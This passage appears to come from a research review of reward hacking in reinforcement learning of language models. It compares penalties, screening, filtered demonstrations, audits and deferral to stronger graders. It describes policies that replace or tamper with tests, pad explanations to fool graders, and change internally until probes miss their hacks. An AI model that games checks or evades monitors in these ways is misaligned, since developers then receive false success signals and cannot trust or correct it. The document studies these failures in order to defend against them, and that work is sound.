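The result for the 70% version is more surprising. On fixed responses, it was clearly a worse grader than Qwen3 235B, because it caught about as many hacks (70%) but wrongly flagged 30% of honest responses. However, its mistakes followed no pattern, so the policy could not learn to write hacks that it would miss. This matches the contrast between random and reproducible errors that Burns and colleagues found with fixed labels.

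Random mistakes can still make hacking worthwhile if there are enough of them. Let e be the second grader's error rate and s the share of problems that the policy can solve honestly. With a penalty of 3 points, the average rewards are

hacking: 0.5 + 3e

honest work: 0.5 + 3s − 3e

With the paper's figures, the second grader's error rate (e) is 10% and the policy solves 35% of problems (s), so hacking earns 0.80 and honest work earns 1.25. If e rises to 30%, hacking earns 1.40 and honest work earns 0.65. Hacking earns more whenever e is greater than half of s. For honest work to earn more, e must be below 17.5% when the policy solves 35% of problems, and below 2% when it solves only 4%. The second grader therefore has to be most accurate on the hardest problems, where it is probably least accurate.

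A grader's errors grow during training when they follow a pattern. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the grader, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models that weren't used in those runs fell by 30–34% on the same responses, so a second opinion from any of them would have helped less than their accuracy before training suggested.

Initial accuracy was also a poor guide to how many problems the trained policies would solve. GLM 5.1, another large language model, was 85% accurate before training and Qwen3 235B was 86% accurate, but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. The more capable graders generally lost less accuracy during training, although the team compared only four. Letting the graders reason before answering made Qwen3 235B more robust and GLM 5.1 less robust.

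### Screening and penalties with imperfect graders

Penalties based on the probe changed the policy internally until the probe missed hacks it would have caught at the start. Screening with the probe caused no such change, but policies still learned to hack by relying on mistakes the probe had made from the beginning. When language models replaced the probe as the second grader, screening had no advantage over penalties.

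This is probably because a penalty makes a flagged hack score lower than an unflagged one, so training directly rewards anything that avoids a flag. With screening, a flagged hack has no effect on the update, but an unflagged hack still earns full reward, so the model can still learn to exploit the second grader's existing errors.

Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking. Wong and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between hacking and penalty strength, which they measured as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. Small or infrequent penalties did not reduce hacking at all, because hacking still earned the policy more reward even after the penalty. But when the team made the penalty proportional to the second grader's score and doubled its weight, the policy stopped solving problems in 40% of runs and produced useless responses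 that the second grader did not flag.

A run can also look successful even though it has made the second grader worse at detecting hacks. In one run with a sensitive probe and a penalty, no hacking appeared. Early on, the probe flagged about 60% of responses, all of them honest, and the policy gradually learned to avoid those flags. By the end, the probe detected 48% of the hacks in a standard collection, down from 89%. If the policy had started to hack later, about half of the hacks might have gone unnoticed.

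Training the probe on examples from the task itself worked better. The team collected hacks from three runs that had no second grader, trained a probe on them, and repeated those runs with penalties from the probe. Hacking did not break out in any of the repeat runs. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven new runs, but in those the policy again changed internally in ways that lowered the probe's scores. A developer can use this method only after letting some policies hack and recognising the hacks.

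### Easier problems with the same loophole

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the coding problems. They built three training sets of 992 problems each. Before training, the policy solved an average of 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Their other coding experiments used the hard set.

Without a second grader, all ten runs on the hard set hacked, compared with six of ten on the easy set. Ten runs per set are too few to estimate the size of that difference confidently. The evidence on timing is firmer, since hacking began an average of 70 steps later on the easy set (p < 0.001). Policies trained on the easy set also solved about 4 percentage points more of the test problems. Hacking hardly changed when the team extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, so the easier problems had not merely delayed it.

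The easy set contained the same loophole. A policy that replaced the tests was as certain to pass on an easy problem as on a hard one, so the tests were no more reliable on easy problems. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of difficulty, and its result agrees with what Lyu and colleagues found for empty answers to mathematics problems.

Less hacking on an easy training set is therefore not by itself evidence that the grader is more reliable there. The model hacked in six of ten runs, so easy problems offer limited protection when every problem contains the loophole.

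### The medical and biography tasks

For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues combined the changes that had helped with coding. They made the second grader more sensitive and replaced hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger model when the second grader was a language model, and screening instead of penalties when it was a probe.

On the medical questions, the original probe did not reduce hacking. With the changes, hacking fell by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a policy trained without the loophole, while performance fell by about one point. The language model with the same kind of changes reduced hacking by 23 points without reducing performance. In an earlier check, the probe had caught 75% of hacks at this setting but wrongly flagged 48% of other responses, so screening probably removed a large share of honest responses along with the hacks.

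That imprecision may have been useful. Wong and colleagues say they chose a sensitive second grader for screening so that it would remove many attempted hacks as well as the full ones. In the coding task, screening with perfect labels had not removed those attempts. A grader that correctly identifies every hack can therefore be worse for screening than one that also flags everything resembling a hack.

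The biography results are a reason not to rely on discarding suspected cheating. The probe caught about 68% of hacks in the data the team used to set it up, but only about 30% of those that appeared as the policy learned to hack. All the changes together reduced hacking by just 9 points, and the easier data and the screening made the result slightly worse. With the stronger language model, hacking fell by 86 points. The policy then invented fewer facts, but it still did not learn as many true ones, and its accuracy score ended at 0.32, compared with 0.49 when it trained without the loophole.

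### Correct answers that taught hacking

Screening during reinforcement learning has to work on responses that keep changing. Training on a fixed set of correct answers avoids that difficulty, but it can still teach a model to hack. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) demonstrated this with GPT-4o-mini and simple coding problems. Each prompt included several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to add a special case for the wrong test, which the researchers counted as a hack.

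They built the training set in three steps:

1. They told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution. It hacked in 28% of its responses.
2. They sampled ten responses per problem and kept only non-hacks. A language model did the first check, and the researchers then inspected the data by hand and removed two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
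3. They deleted the instruction from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses.

The fine-tuned model hacked more often than the original on new problems of the same kind, and nearly as often as a model trained only on hacks. The second comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the hacks-only model trained with the instruction still in its prompts and so could have learned to hack only when told to.

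In the more informative comparison, training on the same correct answers with the instruction left in place lowered the hacking rate. The final answers were equally correct with or without the instruction, so the difference must come from how the rest of the response related to the prompt. Thinking about how to pass the tests is a reaction to the instruction when it is present, but if it is deleted, the model learns to think this way without being asked.

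Readers of the post objected that the reasoning kept in the training data was suspicious. The responses included the model's written reasoning, but the filter checked only the final code, so the data was perfectly labelled for code but not for reasoning. The researchers found that 50% of the reasoning mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one test was wrong. In one response, the model considered working around the incorrect test, then decided to write the correct function first.

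Azarbal and colleagues mostly accept this, which is close to their own explanation. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded answer, including the consideration of a hack that the model then rejected. Their tests on other models support a role for the visible reasoning. The same data raised hacking in GPT-4o and lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, but every model hacked more than when trained with the instruction in place. If the only cause were a hidden trace that GPT-4o-mini leaves in its own writing, other models should not have picked it up.

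The researchers did not train a model on the code alone, which would have shown how much of the effect depends on the reasoning. They also say this procedure is almost certainly not why frontier models hack, since developers do not normally ask for hacks and then hide the request. But a developer who screens responses by their final answers would keep the same kind of reasoning whenever a policy considers cheating and then solves the problem properly.

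### A filter that worked

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for discarding hacks. In its task, a model has to combine a list of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives the puzzle in one file and the test in another, and can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. Checking the expression against the original puzzle always reveals which it did.

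The researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it could not find an answer, and about 1.2% of the retained solutions (fewer than 200) were hacks. Keeping only solutions that pass is common practice, but it cannot remove hacks that pass the test.

They then fine-tuned models on this data and trained them further with GRPO, using the test as the main reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had not learned to cheat from reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the contaminated data, it cheated on 96% of puzzles by the end of reinforcement learning. A handful of demonstrations had shown it how to cheat, and reinforcement learning then made it cheat more often.

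When the researchers used the true answers to remove the hacks from the fine-tuning data and kept the reinforcement learning the same, cheating stayed near zero throughout, even though the test would have rewarded it at every step. The policy solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried.

The filter probably has to be thorough. In a separate experiment with smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues used 2,000 demonstrations each time and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time in all three cases, and a lower share of hacks only delayed this. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% cheating with the smallest share and roughly 45–52% with the larger ones. A filter that cut the hacks from 20% to 5% would therefore have reduced cheating considerably in Qwen2.5-3B but hardly at all in Llama-3.2-3B.

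Penalizing hacks during reinforcement learning also reduced cheating, to below 20%, even in the contaminated model, which kept improving at the real task. A successful hack earned between 0.25 and 0.75 points instead of 1, more than failing but less than solving the puzzle. Telling the model in the prompt not to tamper with the test suppressed cheating faster, but the stricter wording reduced the share of puzzles solved to zero.

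### Why one filter held and the others leaked

The first difference is what the filters left behind. In the Countdown data, o4-mini tended to cheat after failing to find a solution, so the solutions that remained after filtering probably contained little tampering or talk of tampering. In the LeetCode runs, many correct solutions also replaced the tests, and in the GPT-4o-mini data, many correct solutions came with reasoning about how to pass the tests. The filters in these two cases judged the outcome, so they kept responses that had a good outcome but also contained the behaviour that leads to hacking.

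This suggests screening for the behaviour instead. In the LeetCode task, the second grader would remove every response that replaced the tests, even if its solution worked. If Wong and colleagues are right about the cause, hacking should then almost never emerge. They did not report that experiment with true labels, and their runs with sensitive probes only approximate it. The rule is also harder to apply to the medical questions, where agreeing with the patient is often correct.

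It also matters whether filtering happens once or throughout training. Khalifa and colleagues filtered one fixed set of demonstrations, so any suspicious behaviour they missed could not become more common within it. In the LeetCode task, the second grader had to screen 256 new responses at each of 400 steps. If one update slightly reinforced a habit, the habit appeared in more of the next step's responses, and the grader had more of it to catch.

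The Countdown filter also had the advantage of protecting a model that did not find the hack by itself. Two of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, with no demonstrations. Cleaning the fine-tuning data could not have prevented that, because these models had not trained on any. Qwen3-4B also learned to hack without demonstrations on LeetCode problems, going from almost no attempts to hacking in every run on the hard set. Khalifa and colleagues tested the clean data only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the filter's success shows that a developer can avoid teaching a model a hack, but not that the model won't discover one by itself.

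A developer could guard against both routes by cleaning the demonstrations first and then applying penalties during reinforcement learning. To apply the penalties, Khalifa and colleagues needed only to detect that a file had changed, whereas filtering the demonstrations required knowing whether each of 15,599 solutions really solved its puzzle. That is easy to check for arithmetic, but a weak grader cannot check it on harder work.

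## What information can reveal a grader's confident errors?

A developer who gives reward only where the grader is reliable first has to find out where that is. Moya and colleagues prove that the grader's own verdicts cannot settle the question. They consider everything a developer could log during training: each prompt, response and verdict, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. They then prove three limits on any method that uses only this record:

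- No monitor can reliably detect whether accepted errors exist. Its alarm goes off equally often whether some accepted responses are wrong or none are.
- No monitor can guarantee to identify which accepted responses are wrong, even if the developer knows that some are.
- No correction to training can guarantee to make accepted errors rarer without making correct responses rarer too.

### Two worlds with the same record

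All three proofs compare worlds that differ only in which accepted responses are correct. Suppose the grader accepts 60 of a policy's 100 programs, and 40 of those 60 work. In a second world, those 40 are faulty and the other 20 work. Both worlds start with the same policy, grader and random choices, so the policy writes the same first program. The grader returns the same verdict because its verdict doesn't depend on whether the program actually works. The training algorithm then makes the same update, the policy writes the same next program, and the two records match at every step.

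A monitor that examines one of the 60 programs reaches the same conclusion in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them. Random guessing does not help, because the monitor's error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Moya and colleagues prove the limit on detection by comparing a world that contains accepted errors with one in which all 60 programs work. The record is again the same in both, so the monitor either raises a false alarm in one world or misses the errors in the other. Control fails because an update that makes the 20 faulty programs less likely in the first world makes the 20 working programs less likely in the second.

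Collecting more verdicts from the same grader leaves the records identical in both worlds. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting policy does too, because the penalty is the same in both. Moya and colleagues illustrated this in a small simulated problem with a different penalty, on the steepness of the reward. They scored each run under two opposite sets of labels, A and B. Without the penalty, accepted errors fell and correct responses rose throughout the run under B, but never under A. With the strongest penalty, this happened for less than a quarter of the run under A and never under B. Tuning the penalty changed which set of labels gave the better result, but the record could not be used to tell which set was true.

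The limits rule out guarantees, but a method may still work on a particular task. A developer who knows that hard-coding the expected outputs is always wrong can reject any hypothesis under which such programs are correct. That knowledge comes from understanding the task and can't be found in the grader's verdicts.

### Does a confidence score help?

The proofs cover a grader that only accepts or rejects, but the same argument applies to one that also gives a confidence score. The grader computes the score from the prompt and the response, so the score is the same in both worlds. The score is informative only if the developer assumes that it tracks correctness.

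Suppose 1,000 accepted responses each have a score of 0.95, and the developer assumes that 95% of them are right. The developer then expects about 50 confident errors but doesn't know which responses they are. If all 50 come from one trick, the policy can still learn that trick.

The assumption also has to hold for the current policy's responses. In Wang's experiments with grade-school mathematics, a score calibrated before training gave high confidence to more and more wrong answers as the policy changed, and nothing in the training record distinguished those answers from right ones.

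*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that an AI grader that asks for help when unsure needs confidence calibrated to the most reliable oversight available. Training a grader directly on that oversight can provide this calibration, but general-purpose language models do not have it by default. So the developer needs labels from a better source before the weak grader's confidence is very informative.

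### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger grader

Deferral, which Jung and colleagues used to compare chatbot answers, uses the better source only where the weak grader is unsure. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied it to reinforcement learning in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*. They trained a reward model on 6,766 pairs of responses to predict which one people preferred. The model also estimates how far a new pair is from its training data. Pairs above a distance threshold go to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict.

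They tested the system on RM-Bench, a set of comparisons in which an appealing style can hide a worse answer:

| Comparisons sent to R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain sent | Accuracy, random ones sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertainty helped identify which comparisons needed R1. But when the system sent 44.1% of comparisons to R1, it was still 6.2 points less accurate than R1 alone. The whole gap came from comparisons the reward model judged confidently, because R1 judged all the others.

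The benefit in training was smaller. A policy trained with 18.3% of comparisons sent to R1 won 29.8% of its contests on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, compared with 28.5% when a similar number of comparisons were chosen at random and 28.1% when the reward model was used alone. Xu and colleagues did not measure how often the policies exploited the reward model's confident mistakes.

Deferral by uncertainty cannot correct the weak grader's confident errors, because the stronger grader never receives them. Lowering the uncertainty threshold sends more cases to the stronger grader, but confident errors are sent last. To find them, a developer also has to send some cases where the weak grader is confident, chosen without regard to how confident it is.

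### Correcting the update with audits

Moya and colleagues build their remedy on checks of this kind. An audit reveals whether an accepted response is truly correct, which rules out every world where it has the opposite label. Their correction uses audits in four steps:

1. Audit a random sample of the accepted responses.
2. Use the errors found to estimate h, the direction of parameter change that raises the probability of accepted errors fastest. If each response had a 25% chance of an audit, count each error four times to make up for those missed.
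3. Remove the part of h that lies along g, the direction that raises the average reward fastest. What remains, h⊥, is at right angles to g.
4. Subtract λ × h⊥ from the ordinary update, where λ sets the strength of the correction.

The third step protects correct responses. Errors and correct responses share parameters, so simply subtracting h can make both rarer. Moving along h⊥ leaves the total acceptance rate unchanged, at least for a very small step, so any probability the correction removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

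Accepted errors become rarer if the correction outweighs the push from the reward:

λ × |h⊥|² > h · g

Suppose g = (3, 0) and h = (2, 1). Then h · g = 6 and h⊥ = (0, 1), so λ must be greater than 6.

| Correction | Change in correct responses | Change in accepted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | +3 | +6 |
| Subtract 4 × h | −1 | −14 |
| Subtract 8 × h⊥ | +11 | −2 |

The proof assumes exact gradients, a grader that never rejects correct work, and audits that cover every accepted error the policy might produce. Partial coverage can be enough if the errors found point in roughly the same direction as the ones missed. But a kind of error that the audits never cover may point in a different direction, and then the correction won't oppose it.

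The team first tested the method on bandits, simulated problems in which the policy picks one response to each prompt and the researchers know every correct label. Correct responses and accepted errors were equally common at the start. With full audits, the correction steadily increased correct responses and reduced accepted errors. Subtracting h without the third step reduced both at first. Ordinary training increased accepted errors. When audits covered a smaller share of the accepted responses, more errors remained at the end.

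They then returned to the digit-replacement task, where ordinary GRPO had left almost none of the accepted answers correct. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5% of answers were correct. The correction raised this to 97.2% when they audited every accepted response, and to 95.2% when they audited a random quarter, or about 72 responses per run.

Removing the part along g mattered less here than in the bandits. Without that step, the policy ended about as accurate, reaching 98.4% with full audits and 96.1% with a quarter of the audits, but it improved more slowly. After five rounds of full audits, 65.6% of its answers were correct, compared with 85.0% with the step. Each run produced only 320 training responses and the audits were never wrong, so the result may not hold for long runs with fallible auditors.

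### Which responses to audit

Where scarce audits go matters a great deal. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* on the LeetCode task, where a policy can replace the function that runs the tests. They first audited the groups with the fewest accepted responses, because an accepted error gets the largest advantage when the other attempts fail. If all rejected responses earn the same reward, an accepted error in a group of sixteen has an advantage of 3.75 when it is the only accepted response, 1.68 when four are accepted, and 0.56 when twelve are.

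The reward for a caught error matters too. An accepted program earned 3.5 points and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a group contains four hacks and twelve failures, and an audit lowers the hacks' reward to 0.5, all sixteen rewards are equal and the group produces no update. Li and colleagues instead gave each caught hack −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. In the same group, this changes the hacks' advantage from +1.68 to −1.68.

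They started from a policy that hacked in about 24% of its responses and trained it for 40 more steps, auditing a third of the accepted responses. In the last ten steps, the hacking rates were:

| Responses audited | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single responses at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest accepted responses first | near 0% |

The random audits barely helped, even with the same penalty and the same share of accepted responses. Targeting didn't help without the penalty either. When a caught hack earned 0.5, auditing the eight groups with the fewest accepted responses at each step left the rate at 46%. The budget mattered too, since auditing a fifth of the accepted responses was enough but auditing a tenth was not.

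This seems to conflict with the digit task, where random audits of a quarter of the responses worked. Those audits probably worked because Moya and colleagues counted each error they found four times, which made the correction as strong on average as with full audits. When Li and colleagues tried a similar weighting on the Countdown number puzzles, it suppressed hacking, but the resulting policies solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than policies trained with targeted audits. They attribute this gap to the randomness of such large corrections.

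Li and colleagues could have run an exact check on every response in both of their tasks, so their limit on audits was artificial. They warn that training would push the policy toward any blind spots the stronger grader had.

### How many audits are enough, and for how long?

Random audits can also measure how reliable a grader is. If a share e of the accepted responses is wrong, n random audits find no errors with probability (1 − e)^n. To find the largest error rate that is still plausible after a clean audit, set this probability to 5%:

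(1 − e)^n = 0.05

For small e, the solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If 300 audits find no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 audits with no errors. One error among the 300 audits would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The audit sample has to come from the verdicts that earn reward. If a developer gives reward only above a confidence threshold, 300 audits of all accepted responses may include few that earned it. The bound on the error rate is also much weaker for any one kind of response. If 15 of the 300 are geometry problems, finding no errors in those 15 shows only that the error rate on geometry is below about 18%.

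Even a perfectly drawn sample describes only the policy that produced it. Suppose 0.3% of accepted responses use a trick that fools the grader. The 300 audits have a 41% chance of missing it, and the 1% bound still holds. If training then spreads the trick to 30% of accepted responses, the bound no longer holds for the new policy, even though the grader is unchanged.

An inequality that Moya and colleagues use in analysing penalties gives an idea of how quickly this can happen. Let K be the KL divergence between the current policy and the audited one, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The probability of an accepted error can have changed by at most

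√(K/2)

At K = 0.02, this adds 10 percentage points, so a developer's earlier bound of 1% becomes 11%. At K = 2, the audit guarantees nothing. The policy may not have moved toward errors at all, but the developer needs new audits to find out.

Repeating the audit at every checkpoint requires many more cases. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the error rate was below 1% at each of 40 checkpoints. A simple method is to divide the 5% risk equally among the 40 audits, which raises the upper bound after n cases with no errors from 3/n to about 6.7/n. Each checkpoint then needs about 670 cases with no errors, or nearly 27,000 in total, and the policy can still change between checkpoints.

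Audits used to correct training can also become outdated. Moya and colleagues note that a direction that reduces errors for one policy may have a weaker or even opposite effect as the policy changes. Every audit also needs someone who knows the right answer, so audits cannot distinguish an honest policy from an evaluation simulator on tasks that nobody can check.

### Testing the grader before training

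A developer can look for a grader's weaknesses before the policy finds them by writing responses that might expose one and seeing how the grader scores them. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, studied this with a task in which a program can compute the true quality of every response. In the task, a set of rules allows or blocks a request from an AI agent, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. The policy has to explain the decision. Because there are only 124,416 possible requests, an exact grader can work out which features settled each decision and check whether the explanation cites those features and no others.

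The researchers weakened this grader in seven ways. Before any training, they compared six of the weakened graders with the exact one on test explanations they had written, some faithful, some incomplete and some padded with every feature. They tested the seventh, which uses a language model to read the explanations, only after the original training runs. The *selection error* is how often the weakened grader prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The *signed gap* is the weakened grader's average score minus the true score, so a positive value means it scores too high on average.

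The team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against each grader. The policy started with a true score of 0.731. The selection errors and signed gaps below come from a second comparison the team made after the original runs, using the kinds of rules the policy had trained on. Two values in the last column come from two runs.

| What the grader checks | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
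|---|---|---|---|
| The exact reasons | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Whether the explanation includes the needed features | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| The exact reasons, with 15% of features misread at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
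| The exact reasons, with a language model reading the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The grader that checks whether the cited features are enough always passes an explanation that cites every feature, and the policy learned to cite nearly all of them. In one run, the reward reached 0.940 on 96 new requests while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in the run cited eight features, five of them irrelevant, and the grader gave it full marks.

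The policy trained with the language-model grader finished about level with those trained on exact rewards. The researchers had informally expected it to exploit the grader, which gave the starting policy 0.884 when the true score was 0.731. The second comparison suggests that this didn't happen because the grader rarely preferred the worse explanation. However, this was a single run, and the comparison was made afterwards, so it did not predict the outcome.

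Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss in true score compared with exact training:

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of training steps that produced an update

The estimated β is 1.81 for graders that err upward and 0.77 for graders that err downward. In the run that reached 0.940, 54.7% of steps produced an update, so the formula gives a predicted loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20, but that run was included in the fit.

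The team then repeated the work with new training software, committing to predictions in advance and varying the model, the starting skill and the numerical precision. In all ten new comparisons, the grader that ignores padding again left the policy with a lower true score than exact training did, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. Graders that err upward again did more damage for a given selection error, by an estimated factor of 3.2, but the interval around that estimate runs from 1.0 to 10.5, so the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

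The size of the loss did not replicate. The grader that ignores padding caused an average loss of 0.218 in the original runs, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new ones. For the first new run, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311, and the actual loss was 0.084. The researchers tested whether the number of trainable parameters or the numerical precision could explain the gap, and neither did. They also predicted that a weak policy would exploit the grader if trained for longer, but it did so only when given a better start, which raised its loss from 0.017 to 0.087.

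A test like this needs a trustworthy grader for the test responses, though not for everything the policy will write. It also needs test responses that trigger the grader's errors. The team found the weakness to padding because they had written some padded explanations. An exploit that nobody had thought of would have affected neither the selection error nor the signed gap, and a developer could find it only by auditing what the policy writes during training.
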